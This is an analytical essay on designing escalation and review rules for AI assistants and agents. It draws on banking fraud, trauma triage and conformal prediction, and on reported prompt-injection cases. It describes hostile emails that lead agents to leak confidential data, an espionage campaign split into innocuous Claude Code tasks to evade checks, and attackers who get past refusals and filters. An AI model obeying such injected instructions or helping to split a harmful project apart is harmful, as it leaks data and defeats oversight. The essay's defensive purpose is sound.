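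They do have to show why the person split the money, which software can't easily do. A shop that deposits $9,000 in takings every Friday may leave much the same record as someone who splits $45,000 into five deposits. Adding up the deposits gives a bank good reason to look more closely, but the total doesn't show the customer's purpose.

### From payments to AI escalation rules

The main lesson for AI systems is that a known threshold encourages people to keep their requests just below it. Structuring is better evidence for this than the European fraud figures, which don't show how close payments came to a limit. A support assistant that grants refunds of up to $50 without review would create the same incentive, and customers could learn the limit from experience even if the company never published it. Keeping a running total of each customer's requests would help, as it does for small payments,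 provided the assistant checks the total before classifying the next request.

Designers could also copy the rules that a payee becomes trusted only after an authenticated approval and that a provider loses an exemption when fraud rises. But the second rule works only if someone notices the fraud. Bank customers often notice missing money and complain, whereas a company whose assistant discloses a private file may never find out. The selection problem is also likely to recur, because a good rule sends the riskiest requests to review, so reviewed requests may show more harm than routine ones.

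Banks have two further advantages. They can compare a payment with years of a customer's past behaviour, while an AI assistant may know nothing about a user beyond one conversation. Banks can also often trace stolen money. The FBI reports that its recovery team handled 3,900 cases in 2025 and helped to freeze $679 million, or 58% of the attempted thefts in those cases. The amount frozen equals about 3% of the $21 billion that cybercrime cost Americans that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*.

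Some actions by AI agents are even harder to reverse. A company may be able to restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't take back a trade secret once an outsider has learned it. A rule that is safe enough for small card payments could be much too lenient for irreversible actions.

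## Dangerous tool calls that look like ordinary work

An AI agent can give away a trade secret while working for an honest employee. Suppose the employee asks an agent to summarise the week's correspondence with suppliers, and one of the emails is from an attacker posing as a supplier. The agent mistakes an instruction in that email for part of its task and sends a confidential price list to an outside address.

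This is a prompt injection. Checking the user's identity would not have stopped it, because the employee logged in properly and made a reasonable request. The tool calls are ordinary too, since the agent reads files and sends emails all day. The closest parallel is a fraudster talking a bank customer into making a payment, except that here the attacker has manipulated the software, and the employee may never find out.

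The attack works because language models follow instructions they find in the material they read. Models can't reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's, as a March blog post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains. The project maintains a common standard for connecting AI models to tools.

Criminals have already used this weakness. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker who planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's evaluation sandbox, an isolated environment for automated testing. The sandbox exposed its credentials, including the vendor's keys for using several companies' AI models. The attacker used those keys to keep attacking the vendor and other targets.

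Stolen keys also disguise an attacker, because the AI provider attributes the activity to the keys' legitimate owner. According to the same report, one hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys and blended the traffic with the owners' own. An account's good history is therefore weak evidence about who is using it now.

### Sources and sinks

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) analyses these attacks in terms of sources and sinks. A source is a way to influence the system, such as a web page or an incoming email. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool. An attacker needs both, so a hostile email does little damage if the agent that reads it can't act on it.

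This is useful for an escalation rule because the operator can check its own logs to see what the agent has read and which tools it has used. An attacker who makes an email sound harmless still can't change the fact that it came from outside.

Suppose the invented company's agents send 5,000 emails a day to outside addresses, and one of them is a leak that costs $10,000. If the rule treats all 5,000 alike, each has an expected loss of $2, so a $4 review isn't worthwhile. Now suppose the agents sent 500 of the emails, including the leak, after reading both outside material and confidential files. Each of those has an expected loss of $20. Checking all 500 costs $2,000 a day and, if the reviewer is perfect, prevents the $10,000 loss.

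The software developer Simon Willison uses a similar test for data theft. The danger arises when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world, a combination he calls the lethal trifecta. Source and sink analysis is broader because it also covers harm that requires no private data, such as deleting files.

The Model Context Protocol post concludes from Willison's test that a tool's risk depends on what else is available in the session. A tool that searches emails, for example, can't be classed as safe or dangerous on its own. Users often combine tools from several suppliers, who may not know what the others provide.

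Many useful jobs require all three conditions, which weakens this approach. An agent that answers suppliers' questions has to read outside email, look up private records and send replies. If 4,500 of the 5,000 emails came from such jobs, their average expected loss would be only about $2.22, and reviewing them all would cost more than it saved. The company would need a narrower criterion, such as whether the agent had written to the recipient's address before.

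### Injections that resemble office work

Early prompt injections could be as simple as adding a direct instruction to AI agents to a Wikipedia article. Models that hadn't been trained against such attacks often obeyed. As models became harder to fool this way, attackers began to use social engineering tactics, and OpenAI says the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering.

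OpenAI describes an attack that outside security researchers reported in 2025. An email styled as routine office administration placed a harmful request among ordinary chores and claimed that the assistant was authorised to carry it out. The aim was to have the assistant send an employee's personal details to an outsider. The email used two of the disguises described earlier, making the action sound milder and claiming the authority of a trusted source.

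The attack worked 50% of the time in tests of a single user request, which asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and read every source that might bear on the user's process for new employees. The request was broad and matched the subject of the malicious email, which probably helped the attacker. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* warns that very broad instructions make it easier for hidden content to mislead an agent. The 50% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often injections succeed in general, but it shows that an email with no obvious signs of an attack could work.

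OpenAI also says most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. This is consistent with the 50% figure, since researchers tend to report the attacks that work. But the attacks OpenAI knows of may not be representative either, because its count would leave out any leak that nobody noticed.

### Is filtering as hard as detecting a lie?

One common defence is an "AI firewall", which screens incoming content for malicious injections before the agent sees it. OpenAI says these systems don't usually catch fully developed attacks. It argues that detecting such an attack is as hard as detecting a lie or misinformation, and that the filter often lacks the context it needs.

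This is convincing for a filter that sees only the message. A real email from the personnel department and a fraudulent one could contain identical sentences. The emails differ in whether the sender works for the company and whether the destination belongs to it, and the filter can't determine either from the text.

But some lies are easy to expose by checking the facts. The company can look up an address in its list of approved recipients without judging whether an email sounds sincere. It can also compare a claim of authorisation with its own record of what the employee has approved. OpenAI's argument therefore mainly supports checking the agent's actions as well as the text it reads, and OpenAI itself limits what a deceived agent can do.

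The argument also applies less well to mass attacks, because the same injection sent to thousands of people gives a filter a pattern to learn, while a message written for one target may not. OpenAI still scans for injections and blocks them in real time, as one layer of defense among several. It doesn't report how often firewalls fail, so the best figures come from a related problem.

### A filter in front of a model router

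Many AI services use a router, which sends easy requests to a cheap model and difficult ones to a stronger model. Research has shown that text added to a request can make a router choose the wrong model.

In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a filter that inspects each request before the router does. They trained a small language model on pairs of requests to tell whether the two were of the same kind (both normal or both manipulated) or mixed. The filter compares each new request with four known to be normal, and blocks it if at least three of the comparisons indicate a mixed pair.

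The comparisons mattered. A filter trained to judge requests one at a time did well on open-ended questions but wrongly flagged more than 85% of normal exam and maths questions.

Without any defence, the attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time on average against each of the four routers tested. RerouteGuard reduced this to zero. The other defences did much worse:

- **A filter for improbable text** caught many garbled manipulations but none of the readable ones.
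- **PromptGuard**, a general-purpose filter, stopped about 95% of the attacks, but it also flagged nearly every normal request.
- **LlamaGuard**, another general-purpose filter, was about as accurate as a coin toss.
- **A majority vote among the four routers** had almost no effect, because text that misled one router usually misled the others.

The failure of the general-purpose filters somewhat supports OpenAI's argument, though their developers had not designed them to detect router manipulation. RerouteGuard's success shows that even readable manipulation can leave traces in the text. However, the test attacks used the same three methods as the attacks in the training data, which made them easier to recognise than a new kind of attack would be.

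The filter was also less effective against attackers who adapted to it. Attackers with full knowledge of the router and the filter still succeeded 26% to 32% of the time. Those who could see only the two systems' scores never succeeded, so an operator has good reason to keep a filter's internal details private.

RerouteGuard's false-alarm rate is low, but it would still matter at scale. Zhang and colleagues report an average below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. At 2.5%, a filter on the invented company's 100,000 daily requests would flag about 2,500 harmless ones. Blocking them would turn away honest customers, and reviewing them would cost $10,000 a day. If each takeover would cost the company $2,000, review would be worthwhile only if the filter also caught more than five attempts a day.

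The main limitation for an escalation rule is that the reduction to zero applies to attacks that push simple requests up to the more expensive model, which wastes the operator's money. Someone trying to avoid a check would want to keep a request from being sent up. The routers and models were also well behind today's, so these results show that the approach is promising but not that it would protect a current system.

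### Labels that come from the other side

An escalation rule also depends on information about what each tool does, which may come from the tool's supplier. Under the Model Context Protocol, an AI application, called the client, connects to servers that offer tools. A server can attach labels, called annotations, to each tool.

| Label | Meaning | What the client should assume if the label is missing |
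|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | It may change things |
| Destructive | Its changes may delete or overwrite something | They may |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call has no further effect | It may have one |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside parties or content | It does |

Clients most often use these labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. A client may run a read-only tool immediately but ask before running a destructive one. If the client accepts every label without checking it, a dishonest supplier can get its own tool run without confirmation by labeling it read-only.

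In the current specification, dated July 28, 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. It only recommends that clients ask for confirmation before sensitive operations and show the user what information a tool is about to receive. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, written for software developers, goes further, stating that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on an untrusted server's annotations.

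A server's name is no more reliable than its labels. The Model Context Protocol documentation for Python developers says that a server's identity is self-reported and unverified, and rules out using it for security.

The rule therefore depends heavily on which servers a client trusts. According to the Model Context Protocol post, most clients trust all installed servers equally. Someone who installs a tool because it looks useful may be vouching for its labels without realising it.

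Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked early on how a client could use a label it can't trust. One possible answer is to let untrusted labels add checks but never remove them. A harmful call may go through without review if a client wrongly treats a tool as read-only, whereas wrongly treating a tool as destructive leads to an unnecessary review, though too many of those would cause approval fatigue. This rule is looser than the advice to developers, but it keeps the supplier from exempting its own tool from review.

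An accurate "read-only" label can still make a tool seem safer than it is. An email search tool, for example, can bring both private data and an attacker's instructions into the session. Claude Code's auto mode allows file reads immediately, but its classifier would still check a later attempt to send the data out in a web request.

Some of the new labels under discussion would help clients detect dangerous combinations of tools. For example, a client could require more approvals once the agent had used a tool that exposes it to untrusted content. These labels would still only be hints, and the project's post recommends network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data.

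### Dividing a harmful project into harmless tasks

In the attacks discussed so far, an outsider misleads someone else's agent or misdescribes a tool. The attacker can also be the user, who hides a project's purpose by dividing it into small tasks. The espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 did this with Claude Code.

According to Anthropic's public summary, the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Human operators stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second. Claude carried out the individual tasks without knowing their full purpose, and a check limited to one task at a time would have lacked that context too.

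A running total, like the one European rules require for some small payments, might not help. Payment amounts add up to the total at risk, but tasks have no such amounts. Suppose a rule assigns each of 50 seemingly harmless tasks an expected loss of $0.02. The total is $1, well below the $4 cost of a review, because every estimate rests on the same mistake about the project's purpose. A reviewer would have to look at the tasks together to see what they accomplish.

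OpenAI (2025) similarly reported in October that its models consistently refused openly malicious requests, and that the cyber activity it observed generally involved otherwise innocuous requests. In one case, it found that a criminal whose direct requests had failed was using ChatGPT to produce components instead. Refusals may therefore encourage attackers to split their work into smaller requests. But an operator that keeps a record of refused requests can take them into account when the same user asks for something smaller.

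Some tasks in a harmful operation need no disguise because they are routine. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts in a covert influence operation that used ChatGPT to format data for worksheets and polish work reports. Refusing to format a worksheet would barely have slowed the operation. But the work reports revealed some of the operators' concerns about their own security, so the reports were useful evidence to anyone who read them in context.

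Counting suspicious actions is a poor substitute for that context. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk out of 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the AI contributed, and the actual or potential impact.

The espionage group had a risk score of 100, but it had used only 30 of the attack techniques in a standard catalogue. The median account had used 16, and several low-risk accounts had used more than 30. Across all accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, so the number of techniques explained only about 7% of the variation in risk scores.

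The espionage group stood out because it had linked its techniques into one largely autonomous operation. The type of activity was also informative, since the 54 accounts that had used AI to move through a network after breaking in had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Anthropic is now developing ways to detect harmful activity that extends over many steps.

The study includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so we can't tell from it how well the same signals separate attackers from honest users. Anthropic also designed the risk score, which reflects how worrying a case is rather than how much damage it caused.

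Dividing up work is not suspicious in itself, either. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes attackers whose lead agent split the work among many others running in parallel, apparently for speed. Honest developers organise agents in the same way. The report also says the espionage group's way of working has since spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, from state services to individuals. Publicly available software now provides much of what attackers need, so an operator can't assume that only a well-funded group could run such a project.

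Even a careful review of one account may show only part of a project. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages, in which case no single provider sees everything. A company that runs its own agents is better placed to protect its own systems, because it can log every tool call the agents make there, whichever model they use.

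## Setting the class of a request by the worst it could plausibly be

If an escalation rule classifies a request by its wording, the requester can influence the result. A designer can prevent this by treating each request as the highest-stakes kind it could still be, given only evidence the requester does not control. The name used here, worst-plausible-class pricing, is descriptive and not an established term. The idea comes from older work in statistics and computer security.

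### The procedure

The method has four steps:

1. **List the system's actions by their effect.** "Replaces the phone number that receives login codes" is an effect, while "routine profile update" is only a description.
2. **List the classes a request could belong to**, and estimate the average loss when a request of each class takes the routine path.
3. **Strike out a class only if evidence outside the requester's control excludes it.**
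4. **Price the request at the costliest class left**, and compare that price with the cost of a review.

Suppose a customer of the invented company sends what looks like a question about the phone number on an account. It could be a general enquiry, with an expected loss of $0.02, or a credential change, with an expected loss of $20. A sensible reason for asking doesn't rule out a credential change, because an attacker could give the same reason. The rule therefore uses the $20 figure and escalates the request. But if the assistant has no tool that can change a credential, the company can rule out that class and let the assistant answer.

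An assistant with a tool for changing records can still answer questions freely if the company sets the request's class when the assistant tries to use the tool. At that point the company's software can check which record would change, whatever the conversation was about.

A requester clearly controls the wording of a request and any attached documents, but usually not the company's own logs. Other evidence is harder to judge. The carriers in the SIM-swap experiment accepted recent calls as proof of identity, although an outsider could influence the call record. Before using a record to rule out a class of request, a designer should ask how hard it would be for an outsider to change that record.

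### The worst class and the average

Let S(x) be the set of classes that remain plausible for a request x, and let loss(a, k) be the average loss from taking action a on a request of class k. The rule chooses the action a that minimizes

max of loss(a, k) over every class k in S(x)

In other words, it finds the worst plausible class for each action and picks the action whose worst case costs least. An ordinary cost-sensitive rule instead minimizes the average

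sum of q(k) × loss(a, k) over every class k

where q(k) is the system's estimate of the chance that the request belongs to class k. Suppose the assistant is 99.9% sure that the message about the phone number is a general enquiry.

| Action | Loss if general enquiry | Loss if credential change | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine path | $0.02 | $20 | $0.04 | $20 |
| Review | $4 | $4 | $4 | $4 |

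Averaging treats the request as routine, while the worst-case rule sends it to review. Both use the same losses, but the average also depends on the 99.9%, which the assistant estimated from the message. A better disguise raises that figure and lowers the average loss. The worst case stays at $20 until something other than the message rules out a credential change. Averaging is the better rule when nobody is trying to mislead the system and its probabilities are accurate, because it gives the lowest cost over time.

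Classes should describe what an action does rather than what the requester intends. Suppose the company made "takeover" a separate class, with a loss of $2,000, and its reviewers caught 95% of takeovers. Reviewing a takeover would cost $104 on average, the $4 fee plus 5% of $2,000. If wrongly refusing an honest customer costs $30, refusal has the lower worst-case cost, so a company following the formula would refuse every credential change, even though 99% of these customers are honest. If honest and malicious changes are in a single class, review costs about $5 per request and refusal nearly $30, so the company would review the changes instead.

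The company still has to estimate that 1 in 100 credential changes is a takeover attempt. But that rate comes from its records of the whole class, so one cleverly written message can't alter it.

### Older forms of the rule

Minimizing the maximum loss is a principle of statistical decision theory, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (Wang and Dobriban, 2026) cites Wald's 1945 and 1949 papers for the general framework and sets up its own problem as a game against "nature", which picks the least favourable probabilities. In most applications this opponent is a way of being cautious, but an escalation rule may face a real person who is disguising a high-stakes request as routine.

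The US government applies a similar principle to its computer systems. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199 and issued by the US standards institute NIST, requires federal agencies to rate the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could cause as low, moderate or high. For each of the three, a system receives the highest rating of any type of information it handles, which the guidance in *3.1 selecting security control baselines* calls the high water mark. A companion standard, *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems*, or FIPS 200, then sets the level for the whole system at the highest of the three ratings.

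A system that stores public notices alongside sensitive medical records would therefore need the protection appropriate to the records, even when someone is only editing a notice. The rating depends on what the system holds, so a user can't lower it by describing a task as minor.

The drawback is that some parts of a system get more protection than they need. NIST's control *RA-2 Security Categorization* lets organisations subdivide the levels. The three ratings stay separate when controls are chosen for US national security systems, according to SaltyCloud's *NIST 800-53 Data Classification* (2026). The designer of an escalation rule could similarly rate financial loss and disclosure separately, so that an action risky in only one respect gets only the check it needs.

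### Prediction sets and their guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses data to decide which classes are plausible for a request. It turns a model's output into a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, say 99%. The designer takes past requests whose true class is known and scores how badly that class fitted the model's output for each. They then find the cutoff that would have included the true class in 99% of cases, with a small correction for the sample size. For a new request, the set contains every class whose score is within the cutoff. This may be one class for a clear request and several for an ambiguous one.

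Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) connected these sets to risk-averse decisions in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*. They proved that someone who knows only the set, and wants the best outcome they can guarantee with the chosen probability, should choose the action with the best worst case inside the set. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) states the result in terms of losses, which gives the formula above.

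A company that cares about its average loss needs a different rule, because the remaining 1% of cases could include a disaster. Wang and Dobriban call the pure worst-case rule brittle in this situation and add a penalty for what lies outside the set. If α is the chance that the set misses the true class, the worst average loss from an action is

worst loss inside + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

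with no penalty if the loss outside is the smaller one. Suppose the set for a message contains only "general enquiry" and α is 1%. The worst outcome outside the set is a takeover costing $2,000, so the routine path could cost about $20 on average. The company should still pay $4 for a review, even though the set excludes a credential change. It could safely skip the review only if the set's coverage were above about 99.8%, the same confidence level that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's threshold gives. In tests that included medical diagnosis, Wang and Dobriban found that their method made fewer critical mistakes than the alternatives, especially when outcomes outside the set were costly.

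Their formula assumes that coverage holds for each kind of request, which is generally impossible to guarantee. The usual guarantee holds only on average over all requests. At the invented company, 99% coverage allows 1,000 misses a day, and all 20 takeover attempts could be among them.

The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, roughly that new requests come from the same source as the past ones used to set the cutoff. Attackers break this assumption by choosing requests that the model misclassifies. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, report that changes too small to notice in an image can drastically reduce coverage. Robust versions of the method restore the guarantee if the attacker can change each input only by a limited amount, but they produce larger sets. Such a limit makes sense for an image but is hard to define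 for a message that an attacker can write from scratch.

Designers can also set the cutoff using examples they have attacked themselves. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that a suitable choice of attack on these examples kept coverage near its target over a range of attack strengths. This helps most when the designer has roughly anticipated what attackers will do.

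A more basic limit applies when people keep adapting to the rule. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies systems that a designer retrains as users react, until both settle down. In the paper, L measures how strongly the traffic changes when the rule changes (it is unrelated to the loss L in the expected-cost rule). Once L reaches 1, no method can guarantee coverage in every such environment unless its sets include every class. Below 1, a guarantee is possible but requires more data, about four times as much at 0.5 and a hundred times as much at 0.9.

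This is a worst-case result, so a particular company may do better, though it would struggle to measure its own L. L also falls as manipulation becomes harder. This finding is more useful to a designer because it supports excluding classes only on evidence that is hard to fake. A prediction set can help rank requests, but a company shouldn't rely on one to rule out an attack.

### How far "plausible" should reach

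If every class counted as plausible, the invented company would have to review every request, and the reviews would cost ten times as much as the losses they prevented. The method is therefore useful only if the company can narrow down which classes are plausible.

| Which requests could be a takeover? | Reviews a day | Cost | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any request | 100,000 | $400,000 | $40,000 |
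| Any that would change a login credential or recovery contact | 2,000 | $8,000 | $40,000 |
| Any that reads like such a change, if all 20 attackers disguise theirs | 1,980 | $7,920 | $0 |

Classifying requests by effect costs only $80 more than classifying them by wording, and it catches all 20 attempts if the reviewer is perfect. An attacker can avoid a rule based on wording by rewriting the message, but a rule based on effect applies to any request that would change the credential.

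This holds only if the company's list of credential-changing actions is complete and describes what the software actually does. Meta presumably intended its recovery tool to send a reset link to the account's owner, but the link could go to anyone, so a class based on that intention would have been far too low. Designers therefore have to test what each action does as well as read its specification.

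Logs can narrow the plausible classes for AI agents too. Because the company had a reliable log of what each agent had read, it had to check only 500 of the 5,000 emails its agents sent outside the company each day. Without the log, it would have had to treat all 5,000 as possible leaks and spend $20,000 a day to prevent a $10,000 loss.

### Pricing a sequence of steps

Attackers can also divide a high-stakes action into low-stakes steps. To counter this, the system should assess the combined effect of each tool call and everything already done before allowing the call. For example, if an agent has opened a confidential file and read a supplier's email, the system should treat its next message to an outside address as a possible leak.

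A cumulative limit is enough where effects add up. If the company's assistant can grant refunds of up to $50 without review, the company can also cap unreviewed refunds at $100 per customer per month. A customer's third $45 refund in a month would then go to a reviewer. The company should keep totals by destination as well as by customer, since several customers' refunds may go to one bank account. It can set similar limits on the number of customer records an agent reads or changes.

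Totals help less when the harm depends on a project's purpose, as in the espionage campaign that used Claude Code. The company can still set a request's class by what the agent has gained access to. An agent that has opened the customer database and can contact outsiders could leak the database, whatever the user says the project is for. But an agent accumulates access over a long session, until almost every step looks dangerous. Starting unrelated tasks in a new session, without the earlier material, keeps the set of plausible classes small.

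Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, tested a defence called TrajGuard that repeats its checks throughout an agent's work. One check scores each proposed tool call before it runs, using the user's task and the agent's recent steps. Another scores what tools return before the agent reads it. Both use a language model that has summaries of earlier attacks for comparison. If either score is too high at any step, TrajGuard stops the run.

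On simulated office tasks such as banking and workplace messaging, TrajGuard reduced the success rate of every attack method tested to near zero, and the agent could still do its ordinary work. The result is encouraging, but the summaries came from one of the tested attack methods, which made that method easier to recognise. The main agent was also a small model, Qwen3-4B, and with only 141 test cases, even zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. Unlike a fixed limit on refunds, TrajGuard also relies on a model's judgement of risk, which an attacker may be able to influence.

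### Too many escalations: evidence from trauma triage

The main objection to classing requests by their worst plausible case is that too many harmless ones get escalated. Emergency medicine has detailed figures on a similar trade-off. Ambulance crews decide whether an injured patient should go to a specialised trauma centre or an ordinary hospital. They can err by sending a seriously injured patient to an ordinary hospital (undertriage, the equivalent of a miss) or a patient with minor injuries to a trauma centre (overtriage, the equivalent of a false alarm).

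Missing a serious injury can be fatal, so US trauma systems aim to keep undertriage to 5% and accept overtriage of up to 35%, according to *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022). A review of studies found that actual undertriage ranged from 14% to 34% and overtriage from 12% to 31%. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* states that no inclusive trauma system in the world meets the undertriage targets while keeping overtriage acceptable.

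Eliminating the last few misses adds many false alarms. *The trade-offs in field trauma triage* examined 89,261 patients in the western United States, of whom 5,711 had serious injuries. Crews identified 87.5% of the serious cases. Getting close to 95% would have raised the number of false alarms from 31,104 to 67,927, or about 86 more for each additional serious case found. A small change to one criterion, the cutoff on a scale of consciousness, would have raised detection to 90.4% without a large increase in false alarms.

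*Cost-effectiveness of field trauma triage among injured adults* (Newgard, Yang and colleagues, 2016) estimated that a strategy catching 98.6% of serious cases would cost about $1.3 million for each additional year of healthy life. Existing practice cost $88,000 per additional year, below the study's $100,000 threshold for cost-effectiveness.

The invented company also accepts 99 false alarms for every takeover attempt it reviews. But its reviews cost $4 each, so it spends $400 to prevent a $2,000 loss. Whether a rule escalates too much therefore depends on what a false alarm costs and how much harm a miss would do, as well as on the ratio of false alarms to real cases.

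Designers should also specify whether a false-alarm figure is the share of harmless requests that are escalated or the share of escalated requests that are harmless. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) studied 281,268 injured patients in Ontario. Only 12.3% of patients with minor injuries went straight to a trauma centre, but they made up 52.9% of the patients who did, because minor injuries are so common. At the company, 2% of harmless requests are escalated, but 99% of the requests that reach a reviewer are harmless. Reviewers will notice that almost every request they see is harmless, which makes it harder to keep them alert.

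A better rule may also lose its effect over time. In Ontario, new triage criteria cut undertriage by 15% when they took full effect, but it then rose by 2.4% a year. Tillmann and colleagues suspect that crews gradually went back to relying on their own impressions. *Trauma undertriage at a University Hospital in North Norway* reports that 63% of the hospital's undertriaged patients had met at least one criterion for calling the trauma team. Changing the criteria would not have helped those patients, because staff weren't applying the existing ones. A company can avoid this problem by having software enforce the escalation rule.

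Injured patients rarely try to look healthier than they are, so a designer can't use triage data to judge how well a rule handles disguised requests. The data are useful mainly as evidence of how quickly false alarms can increase when a system tries to eliminate misses.

### Delay and flooded queues

Escalation also makes honest customers wait, and the company can include the cost of that delay in its calculation. A credential change has an expected loss of $20 and a review costs $4, so reviewing remains worthwhile until the delay costs more than $16 per request. It might cost more than that for a customer who can't reach an account they need for work that day. The company could move urgent cases up the queue, but it shouldn't skip the review for them, because any requester can claim urgency.

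Attackers might also flood the queue with fake requests. Little public evidence shows how often this happens, and triage is no guide because Newgard and colleagues did not write their guideline for mass-casualty events. The risk is still worrying, because each fake credential change costs the company $4 to review and may cost the sender almost nothing. An extra 8,000 requests a day would raise the company's review bill to $40,000, as much as the reviews save.

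The more serious danger is that the company relaxes the rule to clear the backlog. If requests take the routine path whenever reviewers fall behind, an attacker can avoid review by flooding the queue instead of disguising the request. Requests should wait until reviewers can get to them, even though this delays honest customers too. The company can limit the backlog by allowing only one pending credential change per account and by requiring a simple automatic check before a request joins the queue. Classifying requests by effect also limits it, because messages that can't change a credential never reach these reviewers, however many an attacker sends.

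## Making the review of escalated requests effective

The calculations so far have mostly assumed a perfect reviewer. Real reviewers approve some harmful requests, and a takeover that a reviewer approves costs as much as one that took the routine path. Rearranging the expected-cost rule gives the share of harmful requests, d, that reviewers must catch for review to pay:

d > c / (p × L)

For the invented company's credential changes, a review costs $4 and the expected loss is $20, so review is worth its cost only if reviewers catch more than 20% of takeover attempts. The people in a large 2026 experiment fell short of this rate, even though it looks easy to reach.

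### The 1,053-tester study

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared it with human approval. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

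The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Combining their decisions with the classifier's would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

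Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start.

Code review shows a similar trend. According to *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code approved 27.9% of it when they had the least experience and 42.4% when they had the most. The share of reviews in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. This may be partly because the code improved or reviewers learned which agents to trust.

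The 13.6% figure may be too low for real reviewers, because the testers had no code of their own at risk and may have been less careful than developers working on real projects. It may also be too high, because the commands were plainly dangerous and should have been easier to catch than a disguised request. Anthropic was also testing its own product and published the result when announcing the new default. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be due to chance, but an independent team has good reason to repeat the study with subtler commands.

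### What those rates would mean for the company

If the company's reviewers did no better than the testers, reviewing all 2,000 credential changes at a cost of $8,000 a day would lose money.

| Catch rate | Where the rate comes from | Losses prevented a day | Gain or loss after review costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Testers after 50 or more prompts | $2,000 | −$6,000 |
| 13.6% | All testers | $5,440 | −$2,560 |
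| 17% | Testers early in a session | $6,800 | −$1,200 |
| 89% | Auto mode's classifier | $35,600 | +$27,600 |

Giving reviewers more breaks would not be enough, since even the testers who had seen few prompts fell short of 20%.

But approving commands during a coding session differs from reviewing credential changes. A prompt interrupts a developer who is trying to finish something else, whereas a reviewer has no other job and can ask the customer for proof of identity. The phone company staff in the SIM-swap experiment did work more like the reviewer's. They refused 11 of 50 impostors, or 22%, which would barely cover the invented company's costs, and the carriers differed so much that the average poorly predicts how any one support desk would do. The company has to measure its own reviewers, for example by placing made-up takeover attempts among the requests they handle.

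The break-even rate also rises as attacks become rarer. If only 1 in 400 credential changes were a takeover attempt, reviewers would have to catch 80% of those attempts.

### Prompts, plans and shortcuts

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. That rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands are harmless. Even a perfect reviewer at the invented company would approve 99% of credential changes.

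The shortcuts people take are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to let almost any command through. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff, a sizeable minority of whom allowed every command that began with "python".

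Asking too often can therefore leave a system with no review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports, 80 of which involved users who had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

If a company's system relaxes a rule whenever people keep approving the same kind of request, the company could also accidentally loosen the rule because its reviewers were tired. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

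Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code proposes before starting work. This suggests that people engage more with a description of a whole job than with one command at a time. A plan appears once, in ordinary language, while the user is still deciding what to do. The 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans, though, because a rejection may only mean that the user prefers another approach.

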